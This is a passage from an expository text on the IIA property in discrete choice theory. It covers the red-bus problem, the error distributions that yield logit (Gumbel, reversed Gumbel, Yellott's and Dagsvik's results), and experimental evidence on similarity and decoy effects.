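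The analyst also can't tell from the systematic utilities which options to merge. In this example, the car and the blue bus have the same utility but aren't duplicates. McFadden makes the point more generally with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People are evenly divided between any two of the three, but when all three are available, half take the pony and a quarter take each bicycle. A rule based only on average utilities can't reproduce this, because the pony would need the same utility as a bicycle to tie with it in a pair and a higher one to beat it when all three are available. The rule also needs information about which options resemble each other, which nested logit supplies by grouping them.

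Another reply keeps both buses on the menu and re-estimates the systematic utilities. If the observed shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 once the red bus is running, lowering each bus's utility by ln 2, about 0.69, makes logit fit perfectly. But logit can fit any positive shares on a single menu, since the analyst can set each utility to the logarithm of the observed share. If the utilities can change freely whenever the menu does, IIA no longer rules anything out, and the model can't forecast the effect of a new option until people have started choosing it. The adjustment also oddly makes the blue bus a worse way to travel just because the company has bought another bus. An analyst could restore the forecast by deciding in advance to subtract ln 2 whenever an option has one duplicate, but this requires the same judgement about what counts as a duplicate.

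Heckman treats the two buses as a violation of the model's assumption that the alternatives are dissimilar. On this view, IIA was only meant for distinct options, so Debreu's example lies outside its scope. This is sensible advice about when to use logit, but forecasters who follow it must give up many of the forecasts people most want, because new products and services tend to resemble existing ones. Proportional substitution may have contributed to McFadden's overestimate of bus use after BART opened, though other faults in the models could have too. Forecasters also need a way to recognise distinct options before the new one arrives. If "distinct" just means that the odds turn out to be constant, then IIA holds for distinct options by definition, and the claim can't be used to forecast anything.

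Whether options are distinct enough for IIA to hold also depends on what the analyst has measured. Suppose half of all commuters own a car, and so choose it over the blue bus by 99 to 1. The other half would have to borrow a car, and so choose the bus by 99 to 1. Let IIA hold exactly within each group. Adding the red bus reduces the car's share from 99% to 98% among the owners and from 1% to 0.5% among the rest. Overall, it falls from 50% to 49.3%, very close to what Debreu would expect. An analyst who knows who owns a car can forecast this correctly by fitting a separate logit model to each group, but one who lacks that information and fits a single logit model to everyone will forecast 33.3%.

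## Which error assumptions imply IIA

Debreu's objection applies to independent normal errors as much as to Gumbel ones. Many economists have gone further and believed that i.i.d. errors alone imply IIA. Carson and colleagues trace this belief to Jerry Hausman and David Wise, who wrote in 1977 that independent normal errors and logit "lead to almost identical empirical results". A widely used econometrics textbook still makes much the same claim.

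I.i.d. errors alone do not imply IIA. They guarantee constant odds between two options with the same systematic utility, because such options differ only in their random errors and so have odds of 1 to 1 on every menu. All the options in Debreu's example are equally good, so its choice probabilities are the same under Gumbel errors as under any other i.i.d. errors. But IIA also requires constant odds between options with unequal systematic utilities, and whether those odds stay constant depends on the shape of the error distribution.

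### Reversing the Gumbel

Changing the sign of Gumbel errors gives a simple counterexample. These *reversed Gumbel* errors are still i.i.d. and have the same variance, but the long tail is now on the left, so large negative errors are occasional and large positive ones are very rare. The difference between two of them is still logistic, because changing both signs only swaps the order of the subtraction. The choice probabilities between two options are therefore exactly those of logit. With systematic utilities of 0 for the train, 1 for the bus and 2 for the car, and λ = 1, a traveler choosing between the car and the train picks the car with probability 88.1%, or odds of 7.4 to 1.

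With all three on the menu, we can find the train's share by inclusion and exclusion. The train loses if its total is below the bus's or below the car's. Adding those two probabilities counts the cases where it is below both twice, so we have to add them back once:

P(train) = 1 − P(train below bus) − P(train below car) + P(train below both)

The two pairwise probabilities are 73.1% and 88.1%. The last term is the probability that the train has the lowest total. If we change the sign of every total, the lowest becomes the highest and the errors become ordinary Gumbel errors, so the logit rule applies with utilities of 0, −1 and −2. The weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which give the train a 66.5% probability of having the lowest total. Its probability of having the highest total is then 1 − 0.731 − 0.881 + 0.665, or about 5.3%. The same calculation gives 24.5% for the bus and 70.2% for the car.

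Adding a bus raises the car's odds against the train from 7.4 to about 13. The bus takes 55% of the train's share but only 20% of the car's, whereas under logit it would take 24.5% of each.

The difference comes from the tails of the two distributions. With Gumbel errors, the train is typically chosen because its own error is very high, which puts it ahead of both the car and the bus. Reversed Gumbel errors seldom rise far above their average, so the train is typically chosen because the errors of the other options are low. One low error is enough when the car is the only other option, but once the bus is running, the car and the bus must both have low errors on the same morning.

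Reversed errors also arise in ordinary logit when commuters with Gumbel errors name their *least* favourite option, the one with the lowest total. The calculation above applies with the roles exchanged, and 70.2% name the train, 24.5% the bus and 5.3% the car. Luce proved in 1959 that no i.i.d. error distribution can satisfy IIA for both the best and the worst choice unless every option is equally likely. Yellott's explanation is that IIA for the best choice requires Gumbel errors, and naming the worst option reverses them. He also proposes an alternative model in which people asked for the worst option reverse only the systematic utilities and keep Gumbel errors with the usual sign.

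### What choices from two and three options reveal

Yellott (1977) asks which i.i.d. error distributions reproduce Luce's rule. He keeps the additive form Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ and assumes that the difference between two errors has a continuous distribution covering every real value. A distribution qualifies only if it matches Luce's rule for every set of systematic utilities. This requirement is needed because any i.i.d. errors match logit when all the systematic utilities are equal.

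Take pairs first. Luce's rule makes odds multiply along a chain, so the car's odds against the train must equal its odds against the bus times the bus's odds against the train. With i.i.d. errors, the odds in a pair depend only on the gap in systematic utility. Write r(d) for the odds at a gap of d. The rule then requires

r(d + e) = r(d) × r(e)

for all gaps d and e. Only an exponential function, r(d) = exp(λd), turns sums into products in this way without jumps, and these odds mean that the difference between two errors is logistic. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had established this in 1957. Normal errors fail the test by a small margin. With the same variance as standard Gumbel errors, they give odds of 2.44 at a gap of 1, so the odds at a gap of 2 should be 5.95. They are 6.40.

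Logistic differences do not determine the distribution of the errors. Gumbel and reversed Gumbel errors both produce them, and in 1964 the statistician R. G. Laha showed that quite different distributions do too. Yellott says the formula behind Laha's example fills at least a page and that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. Such examples exist because subtracting one error from another loses information about their distribution. A distribution's *characteristic function* describes it as a combination of waves, each with a height and a position. Subtracting an independent error with the same distribution squares the heights and cancels the positions, so two distributions that differ only in the positions give the same choice probabilities for pairs.

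Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. Perfect data on choices between two alternatives could therefore confirm that the errors are normal, as Thurstone assumed, but not that they are Gumbel.

Real data on pairs are even less informative. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed a model of animal choice in which each option has a threshold and a fluctuating level of excitation determines which thresholds the animal crosses. His data on pairs fitted his model, Luce's and Thurstone's about equally well, but the models' predictions differ for menus of three. In Dawkins's model, the worst option's share does not depend on how good the middle option is. No model with i.i.d. additive errors satisfying Yellott's conditions can reproduce this.

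Menus of three also identify the Gumbel. Option 1 wins from three when ε₂ − ε₁ is below V₁ − V₂ and ε₃ − ε₁ is below V₁ − V₃. By varying the systematic utilities, we can therefore trace out the *joint* distribution of the two differences. Both contain ε₁, and this overlap preserves the wave positions that a single difference loses. Let c₀ be the characteristic function of Gumbel errors and c that of a rival distribution, scaled to give the same choices from pairs. If the rival also gives the same choices from three options, then

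c(s)·c(t)·c(−s−t) = c₀(s)·c₀(t)·c₀(−s−t)

for all real s and t. Divide one side by the other and write h for the ratio c/c₀. The equation reduces to h(s)·h(t) = h(s + t), the same pattern as the odds in pairs. The only solution that belongs to a probability distribution is h(t) = exp(ibt), where i is the square root of −1, and this corresponds to adding a constant b to every error. Such a constant changes no choice. Among i.i.d. additive errors, then, Gumbel errors are both necessary and sufficient for IIA as soon as the menus include three options.

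The division is valid only because the Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero. Yellott conjectured that three options would be enough to identify any error distribution. He disproved this a year later, though the Gumbel result still holds. *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) constructs two rippled distributions that are plainly different but give the same choices from every menu of up to three options. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* generalises the example by showing that, for any number n, some pair of distributions agrees on all menus of up to n options and disagrees at n + 1.

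McFadden proved an earlier converse in 1974, showing that if i.i.d. additive errors give the logit rule on menus of every size, they must be Gumbel. His proof requires a condition called translation completeness, which holds, for example, if the errors' characteristic function is never zero. Yellott's theorem does not require this condition or any menu with more than three options.

### Coffee, tea and milk

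Yellott also derives the Gumbel distribution from a condition that sounds much weaker than IIA. A person may choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the same person is instead offered k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, and may still choose only one, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should not change. Luce's rule meets this condition because each drink's total weight is multiplied by k. The condition doesn't imply IIA by itself, but it does when combined with i.i.d. additive errors.

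To see why, give every cup its own error. The person takes coffee if the best cup of coffee beats the best of everything else, so only the best error within each type matters. If each error is below x with probability F(x), the best of k is below x with probability F(x) multiplied by itself k times. Choosing from the enlarged menu is therefore like choosing from the original one with errors distributed as Fᵏ. For the probabilities to stay the same whatever the utilities, Fᵏ has to be the same curve as F, moved sideways:

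F(x)ᵏ = F(x + bₖ)

The curve cannot be stretched, because that would change the precision. R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett encountered this equation in 1928 while studying the largest values in samples. The Gumbel distribution is its only solution for errors without an upper or lower limit. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a Gumbel error plus ln k, and adding ln k to the utilities of coffee, tea and milk leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

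With other error distributions, the choice probabilities change as k, the number of cups of each drink, grows. Suppose the choice is only between coffee and tea, and coffee is one unit better. With reversed Gumbel errors, the probability of choosing coffee is 73.1% when there is one cup of each and 81.4% when there are two. With errors confined to a finite range, the person chooses coffee almost every time when k is large, because the largest error among the cups of each drink approaches the same upper limit.

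Yellott's condition is harder to justify than it looks. If identical cups are irrelevant, adding a second cup of coffee while leaving the tea and milk alone should not change the probability of choosing coffee. But with three equally good drinks and Gumbel errors, it raises that probability from 1/3 to 1/2, which is the red bus problem again. Yellott's condition avoids this problem only because it multiplies the number of cups of every drink by the same factor. The derivation also needs a separate error for each cup. As with the buses, this is plausible if errors are mistakes but not if they are tastes.

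### Dependent errors and non-additive utilities

Yellott uses a random shock common to all options to show that, unless errors are assumed to be independent, "there is no hope of identifying" their distribution from choices. For example, a good mood might make all forms of travel equally more pleasant. Adding such a shock to independent Gumbel errors makes them correlated and in general no longer Gumbel, but no choice changes because every option gains the same amount, so IIA still holds.

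With at least three options, additive errors give IIA for all systematic utilities if and only if the differences between the errors are distributed like those of independent Gumbel errors, up to scale and a constant for each option. IIA implies this condition because the argument about odds multiplying along a chain still applies. It forces the choice probabilities into the logit form, except that each option may have its own constant added to its utility, and those probabilities fix the joint distribution of the differences. The common shock is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) that any errors other than Gumbel ones violate IIA, whether or not they are i.i.d.

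Breitmoser bases his statement on theorems that Strauss published in 1979. *Invariance of the distribution of the maximum* (Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues, 2015) presents them as theorems about invariance, the property already seen in logit that total utility has the same distribution whichever option people choose. The paper gives the example of a town with several restaurants. If one restaurant improves, it mostly attracts customers who were least happy at the others, so average satisfaction rises among those who stay. Under invariance, satisfaction ends up with the same distribution at every restaurant.

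Strauss proved that logit is the only model with independent additive errors that has this property for all systematic utilities. For independent errors, invariance and IIA thus pick out the same model. With dependent errors they come apart. Strauss found that invariance then holds whenever the probability that every error is below its own limit, z₁ to zₙ, has the form

φ(H(exp(−z₁), …, exp(−zₙ)))

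where H is a homogeneous function, meaning that multiplying all its arguments by a number multiplies its value by a fixed power of that number. If H is a simple sum and φ(y) = exp(−y), the errors are independent and Gumbel. Other choices of H make errors correlated, and nested logit is among the models they produce. Nested logit has the invariance property and violates IIA.

The remaining assumption to relax is that utility is a sum. Suppose the car gets three random numbers between 0 and 1 and the bus gets two, each option's score is its highest number, and the option with the higher score is chosen. The car wins with probability 3/5, because each of the five numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Adding a train with one number lowers the car's probability to 3/6 and the bus's to 2/6, so their odds are still 3 to 2. IIA holds exactly, although the scores are not Gumbel and are not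 defined as a systematic utility plus an error. However, they can be converted to that form without changing their ranking. If S is a score, −ln(−ln S) has the distribution of a standard Gumbel error plus ln 3 for the car, ln 2 for the bus or ln 1 for the train.

Dagsvik (2016), in *What independent random utility representations are equivalent to the IIA assumption?*, proves that if Luce's formula holds for every selection of weights, each utility is an increasing transformation of a systematic utility plus a Gumbel error. He assumes that the utilities are independent, that each option's weight determines the distribution of its utility, and that these distributions are smooth and strictly increasing. The result also requires an unlimited supply of options.

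The proof sets an option of weight w against m options of weight 1. Luce's formula gives the first option a probability of w/(w + m). Let F₁ be the distribution function of a competitor's utility, and let Y be F₁ evaluated at the first option's utility. Given Y, all m competitors fall short with probability Yᵐ, so the average of Yᵐ must equal w/(w + m) for every m. Because Y lies between 0 and 1, these averages determine its distribution, which must be P(Y ≤ y) = yʷ. An option of weight w therefore behaves like the best of w independent draws from F₁, just as the car and the bus did above.

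Lindberg had reached the same conclusion in a 2012 thesis. His version allows utilities to range over any interval but adds a complicated regularity condition on their densities, as he and Smith explain in *A note on a recent paper by Dagsvik on IIA* (2017). They also give a counterexample for a limited number of options. Carson and colleagues think the counterexample is unlikely to matter for most applied work.

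| Background assumptions | What IIA then requires |
|---|---|
| Additive i.i.d. errors, choices from pairs only | Logistic differences between errors (Gumbel errors are sufficient, not necessary) |
| Additive i.i.d. errors, menus of two and three, all systematic utilities | Gumbel errors (necessary and sufficient) |
| Additive errors that may be dependent, at least three options, all systematic utilities | Differences distributed like those of independent Gumbel errors, up to scale and constants |
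| Independent utilities that need not be sums, unlimited options, smooth distributions | An increasing transformation that turns every utility into a systematic utility plus a Gumbel error |

### Shoes, crackers and power plants

Carson and colleagues found the reversed Gumbel by accident, when a sign error in their simulation code produced choices that logit fitted badly. Their running-shoe example shows how much the shape of the errors can matter. A shopper chooses among five pairs with systematic utilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. With Gumbel errors, the worst pair gets 7.6% of sales and the best 43.7%. With reversed Gumbel errors of the same variance, the figures are 3.2% and 52.7%. Normal errors give about 6% and 45%, which is between the two but closer to the Gumbel. The gap between the two Gumbel models widens as the number of options grows, so it could easily have been missed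 in early comparisons with only three or four options.

They suggest this might help explain why new products so often sell worse than market researchers predict. If the worst pair were a new model, an analyst who wrongly assumed Gumbel errors would forecast more than twice its true sales. But the example holds the systematic utilities fixed, whereas an analyst normally estimates them from choices, and the estimates can compensate for much of the mismatch. In simulations with reversed Gumbel errors and true weights of 1, 2 and 1 on three attributes, logit estimated weights of about 1.37, 2.74 and 1.37 with five options, and about 1.6, 3.2 and 1.6 with 11. In each case all three estimates are too large by the same proportion, as if the analyst had got the relative importance of the attributes right but the precision wrong.

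Assuming the wrong error shape can also lead analysts to misdiagnose why IIA fails. In the same kind of simulated data, with 500 people, a standard test rejected IIA 30% of the time with five options and 48% with 11. Analysts who see such a rejection usually conclude that tastes vary across people or that errors are correlated, but neither was true in these simulations.

Carson and colleagues then fit three models to six datasets and find that reversed Gumbel errors fit better than Gumbel errors in all six. However, three of the datasets come from a single study, in which managers of coal-fired power plants chose how to comply with limits on nitrogen oxides. The managers minimise cost, and a reversed Gumbel error in cost is an ordinary Gumbel error in utility. The winning model for the power plants is therefore the usual logit rule, as Carson and colleagues point out. The table arranges the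 results by the formula for the choice probabilities. Its entries are log-likelihoods, the logarithm of the probability that each fitted model gives to the observed choices. A higher value means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means that the data are 2.7 times as probable under the better-fitting model.

| Data | Choices | Logit formula | Reversed formula | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
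| Where to fish (4 options) | 1,182 | −1,215.1 | **−1,213.2** | −1,218.9 |
| Hypothetical vehicles (6) | 4,654 | −7,394.6 | **−7,388.8** | −7,389.5 |
| Cracker brands (4) | 3,289 | −3,347.6 | −3,347.1 | **−3,344.5** |
| Deregulated plants (up to 15) | 227 | **−339.1** | −345.4 | −343.2 |
| Public plants (up to 15) | 113 | **−78.5** | −86.3 | −82.4 |
| Regulated plants (up to 15) | 292 | **−359.7** | −365.0 | −366.0 |

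The formula that satisfies IIA is clearly the best fit for the power plant data. It isn't the best fit for the other three data sets, but it trails by more than a few points only in the vehicle data, where normal errors do almost as well as reversed ones. In the fishing data, the fitted logit and reversed models make nearly the same predictions, with a correlation of 0.998. The cracker data come from 136 households that bought repeatedly, but all three models treat each purchase as a separate choice when calculating the likelihood. None of the models allows for unmeasured differences in taste, so an error shape might fit better without being closer to the true one. The results are a good reason to try other error shapes, but fairly weak evidence that errors are generally left-skewed.

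### Logit without Gumbel errors

Some theories lead to the logit rule without any random errors in utility. In one of them, people choose the probabilities themselves, because being precise takes effort. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, describe a chooser who balances the cost of reducing mistakes against the value of choosing correctly, and measure that cost by the reduction in *Shannon entropy*. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. It is 0 when one option is certain and ln n when n options are equally likely. In the simplest version, the chooser picks probabilities that maximise

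Σ pᵢVᵢ − (1/λ)·Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so Vᵢ − (1/λ)(ln pᵢ + 1) must be equal for all options. So ln pᵢ equals λVᵢ plus a constant, which is the logit rule. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, the logit probabilities give an average systematic utility of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Always driving gives a total of 2, and choosing uniformly gives 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The maximum of 2.41 is again the log-sum, which here is utility minus effort, up to a constant.

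This replaces an assumption about errors with one about how concentrated probabilities are penalised, and the new assumption matters just as much. Suppose the chooser instead maximises Σ pᵢVᵢ − 2·Σ pᵢ², which also penalises concentrated probabilities. The odds of choosing the car over the train are then 3 to 1 when only those two are available and 7 to 1 when the bus is added, so IIA fails. It also fails with entropy if precision is penalised more heavily as the menu grows.

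Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay use entropy in a different way in their 2015 model of *rational inattention*. Their chooser doesn't know at first how good the options are and can buy information at a price proportional to the uncertainty it removes. The chooser then takes the option with the highest expected utility. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i | M) = qᵢ·exp(λVᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ·exp(λVⱼ)

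where qᵢ is the probability of choosing i averaged over all the situations the chooser thought possible beforehand, and a higher price of information means a lower λ. Breitmoser notes that this reduces to logit if the chooser's initial beliefs don't favour any option, because the q's are then equal and cancel.

Rational inattention treats duplicates differently from independent errors. A commuter who knows that the red and blue buses differ only in colour learns about both by learning about one. If the car and the blue bus looked equally promising, each had a q of 1/2. When the red bus arrives, the two buses split the blue bus's 1/2 and the car keeps its own, so the car's probability stays at 1/2 when car and bus turn out equally good. This is Debreu's answer, and it violates IIA. A commuter who saw three unrelated options with equal prospects would follow logit and drive a third of the time.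 Rational inattention therefore supports IIA only when the options look equally promising and equally unrelated beforehand.

Breitmoser objects that the entropy cost is a specific functional form, one of many possible measures of uncertainty. He makes a similar objection to McFadden's original derivation. IIA alone gives every option a weight but does not determine how that weight depends on utility. Weights proportional to the square of a money payoff satisfy IIA, as exponential weights do. McFadden added an axiom that ties the odds between two options to their difference in utility, and Breitmoser shows that this amounts to assuming that choices between two options already follow logit.

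His own derivation uses only statements about what leaves choice unchanged. Besides IIA, he requires that adding a constant to every utility changes no probability, and that the odds between two options depend only on their utilities. Labels, the order of presentation and the utilities of other options must make no difference. An option's weight is then a function w of its utility u alone, and for any two utilities u and v and any constant r,

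w(u + r) / w(v + r) = w(u) / w(v)

Raising utility by r must multiply every weight by the same factor, so w is exponential. The proof also assumes that every option has a positive probability and that utilities vary over a whole interval. Under these assumptions, the axioms are necessary and sufficient for logit with a constant λ. The axioms don't explain why anyone would satisfy IIA, since IIA is one of them.

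Breitmoser doubts that people meet all of his requirements. He thinks the weak points are the effects of labels and order and the assumption that λ stays constant across settings. Experimenters often find that raising the stakes hardly changes behaviour, which conflicts with a constant λ. Breitmoser therefore also derives *contextual logit*, which the economist Nathaniel Wilcox had proposed earlier. It divides λ by the range of utilities possible in a given setting, so doubling all the payoffs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. IIA still holds as long as the range depends on the setting and not on the menu. If the range depended on the menu, adding the train to a menu of car and bus would raise it from 1 to 2, and with λ = 1 the car's odds against the bus would fall from 2.72 to 1.65.

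## Whether human choices satisfy IIA

An experimenter can test IIA by putting the same two options on different menus and checking whether the odds between them change. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak tested choices among gambles in 1963 and found that IIA failed but regularity held. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) set out to disconfirm regularity in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They quote Luce's 1977 verdict that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet disconfirmed.

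### Options that resemble each other

Debreu's concert recordings and the red bus are thought experiments that illustrate the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options most like it. The psychologist Amos Tversky named the effect in 1972 and explained it with a theory called *elimination by aspects*. In this theory, the chooser picks a desirable feature at random, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked.

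Suppose the car has one feature, convenience, with an importance of 1. Two bus lines share a low fare, with an importance of 0.8, and each has a feature of its own with an importance of 0.2. Offered the car and one bus, a traveler chooses the car half the time. With both buses running, the importances add up to 2.2, counting the shared fare once, so the traveler chooses the car with probability 1/2.2, or about 45%. This lies between Debreu's 1/2 for exact duplicates and logit's 1/3.

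Similarity also affects choices between two options. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes an experiment with three gambles of about the same average value. Gamble A gave a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50, and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time. If each gamble had a fixed weight, the odds would multiply and people would choose A over C 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. The proposed explanation is that B and C have similar chances of winning, so people comparing them focus on the prizes, where B looks much better.

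Logit also implies that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Rieskamp and colleagues report that this condition failed for 25% of the possible triples in one study of gambles and 26% in another, where the prizes were cigarettes. It failed for 46% when people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these failures are probably sampling error, since experimenters estimate each probability from a limited number of choices.

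Another violation comes from differences in noise. In a 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the standard deviation of the payoffs was 5 cents for one and 50 cents for the other. People chose the safer gamble over a sure loss of 1 cent 75% of the time, and the riskier one 56% of the time, so under IIA the safer gamble should have the higher weight. But they chose the safer gamble over a sure gain of 1 cent only 30% of the time, and the riskier one 50% of the time, which implies the opposite. A difference of 1 cent is easier to notice when payoffs vary by 5 cents than when they vary by 50.

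Breitmoser thinks that behaviour in typical experiments is compatible with IIA, and that the evidence against it comes mostly from experiments designed to study similarity. If so, logit may be adequate for many laboratory menus. This is less reassuring for forecasters, because new products usually resemble existing ones.

### Decoys

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film, and television sets. Each choice involved a *target* and a *competitor*, neither of which was better in every respect, and sometimes a *decoy* that was worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. For example, the target might be a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. A six-pack at $1.80 with a rating of 40 would be a decoy, because it is the same price as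 the target but lower in quality, and still cheaper than the competitor.

The decoy got only about 2% of the choices, yet it increased the target's share by 9 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This is the *attraction effect*, and it violates regularity. If nobody picks the decoy, any change in the other two shares raises one of them, so random variation alone would produce violations. Huber and colleagues therefore predicted in advance that the target would gain, and it did in 18 of 24 comparisons.

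Those comparisons were between different groups of students, but 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. In their choices, the target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. In 69 cases a student chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40 a student chose the competitor only when the decoy was present. The researchers suggest that the effect was smaller in this comparison because some students repeated their earlier answers.

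Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two effects, only one of which violates regularity. Suppose the target and the competitor each start with 50%, and a decoy takes 10%, leaving the target with 48% and the competitor with 42%. The odds of choosing the target over the competitor have risen, which violates IIA, but neither option has gained share, so regularity holds.

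Researchers later found the attraction effect in many other settings, including perceptual judgements, the planning of movements, and choices by animals and even slime mould (Farmer et al., 2016). But most consumer experiments described the products with numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, in which people could judge at least one attribute without a number, for example by tasting a drink or seeing a photograph. None showed an attraction effect. The decoy reduced the target's share as often as it increased it, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between ordinary grape and cherry, the share of ordinary grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

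They then changed only how they presented the options. The table shows the target's share in three of these experiments. For the gambles, they gave the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For the televisions, they showed picture quality either as a rating or as an image.

| Experiment | Participants | With numbers: no decoy → decoy | With pictures: no decoy → decoy |
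|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, larger prizes | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The attraction effect does not depend only on whether attributes are shown as numbers. In a study of televisions with 1,945 people, those who rated the images themselves before choosing showed a small attraction effect, with the target option's share rising from 34% to 41%. But in a study of gambles with 511 people, the decoy had no effect even on the half who estimated the chances on the wheels before choosing.

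*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which gave reliable results. Verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect much smaller. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reviews evidence that decoys can also hurt the option they resemble, especially when the attributes aren't numerical, and that this may depend on how people's eyes move between the options. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that the literature has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the target and the competitor. People with a clear preference have less reason to be swayed by a decoy.

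Regularity fails by a wide margin when people compare unfamiliar products on a few numbers. It is much less clear how often it fails in shops. The null results also mildly support logit. An option that nobody wants has a weight near zero, so adding it should leave the other shares almost unchanged, as it did with the wheels. The null results don't defend logit against the similarity effect, which concerns new options that people do want.

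### Testing IIA with a single menu

Surveys often record only one choice per person, made from the full menu. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test for such data in 1984. Under IIA, the odds of car versus bus among people who took one of the two are the same as if there had been no train. An analyst can therefore fit logit to everyone, then drop both the train passengers and the train option and fit it again. If the model is right, both fits should give the same weights for cost and travel time, apart from sampling error.

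With a single weight, the test statistic is

(b₂ − b₁)² / (v₂ − v₁)

where b₁ is the estimate from the full data, b₂ the estimate from the reduced data, and v₁ and v₂ are their estimated variances. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the estimates. It takes this simple form because the full-data estimate is the most precise one available in large samples if logit is correct. Suppose the full data give a weight of 1.0 with a variance of 0.01, and the reduced data give 1.3 with a variance of 0.04. The statistic is 0.09/0.03 = 3, below the 3.84 needed to reject IIA at the 5% level.

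In small samples, the estimated variances can come out in the wrong order. If v₂ were 0.009, the statistic would be negative, although a squared difference divided by its variance cannot be. The same problem arises with several weights, where the analyst subtracts one matrix from another. Hausman and McFadden suggested treating a negative result as no evidence against IIA. In simulations published in 2007, Simon Cheng and Scott Long found that the rate of false rejections depended on the structure of the explanatory data. They concluded that tests based on removing options were unsatisfactory for applied work.

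The test is also limited because nobody in the survey actually chooses from the shorter menu, and more data cannot fix this. If the model contained only a constant for each option, both fits would reproduce the observed shares exactly and the test could never reject IIA. The test relies on how choices vary with measured characteristics, so a rejection might mean only that the analyst has, say, used cost where the logarithm of cost would have been right. Even a correct rejection does not identify the cause, which in the simulations by Carson and colleagues was only the shape of the errors.

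### Why a population can violate IIA when its members don't

Imbens (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models*, gives an example with three restaurants. Chez Panisse charges $95 and has 10% of the diners, Lalime's charges $80 and has 25%, and Bongo Burger charges $5 and has 65%. If Lalime's closes, logit predicts that most of its customers will go to Bongo Burger, whose share rises to 87%. Imbens thinks it far more likely that they would go to Chez Panisse, because people who like one expensive restaurant probably like another.

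This explanation doesn't require any individual to violate IIA. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a luxury car and a cheap car have equal market shares. Suppose half the buyers care mainly about comfort and give the luxury car a weight of 9 and the cheap car a weight of 1. The other half care mainly about price and have the opposite weights. A second cheap car is then introduced, and every buyer gives it the same weight as the first cheap car.

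| | Luxury car | Cheap car | New cheap car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort buyers, before | 90% | 10% | – |
| Comfort buyers, after | 81.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Price buyers, before | 10% | 90% | – |
| Price buyers, after | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Everyone, before | 50% | 50% | – |
| Everyone, after | 43.5% | 28.2% | 28.2% |

The odds of choosing the luxury car over the other original car stay at 9 to 1 among comfort buyers and 1 to 9 among price buyers, so IIA holds for every individual. But the odds for the whole market rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The new car attracts nearly half of the price buyers but only a tenth of the comfort buyers, so the share of comfort buyers among those who choose one of the original cars rises from half to 63%.

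Market shares that violate IIA therefore don't show that any individual's choices do. To test that, a researcher needs the same person to choose repeatedly from each menu. People's choices vary enough for this test to make sense. John Hey had 53 people choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles in five sessions. On average they changed 11% of their choices between the first session and the second, and everyone changed at least one. But repetition lets people remember their earlier answers, as Huber and colleagues suspected their students did.

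A violation of regularity is more informative about individuals. If adding an option raises nobody's probability of choosing the target, it can't raise the average. A mixture of types therefore can't produce the attraction effect if each type satisfies regularity and the mix is the same for both menus. Random assignment to menus can make the mix nearly the same. When the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%, the average probability of choosing it rose by about 14 points, apart from sampling error. Some people's probability must have risen by at least that much. The data don't identify those people or show how many there were.

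### Which violations a random utility model can explain

The similarity effect rules out independent errors with a common distribution, but not random utility models in general. If the errors for two buses are correlated, a commuter who dislikes one probably dislikes the other, so few drivers switch to a new bus. Differences in taste across the population have the same effect. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) prove in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* that relaxing IIA just enough to allow the similarity effect gives a model that sorts options into groups, with nested logit as a special case. Explaining the choices between Busemeyer's gambles requires errors with unequal spreads instead.

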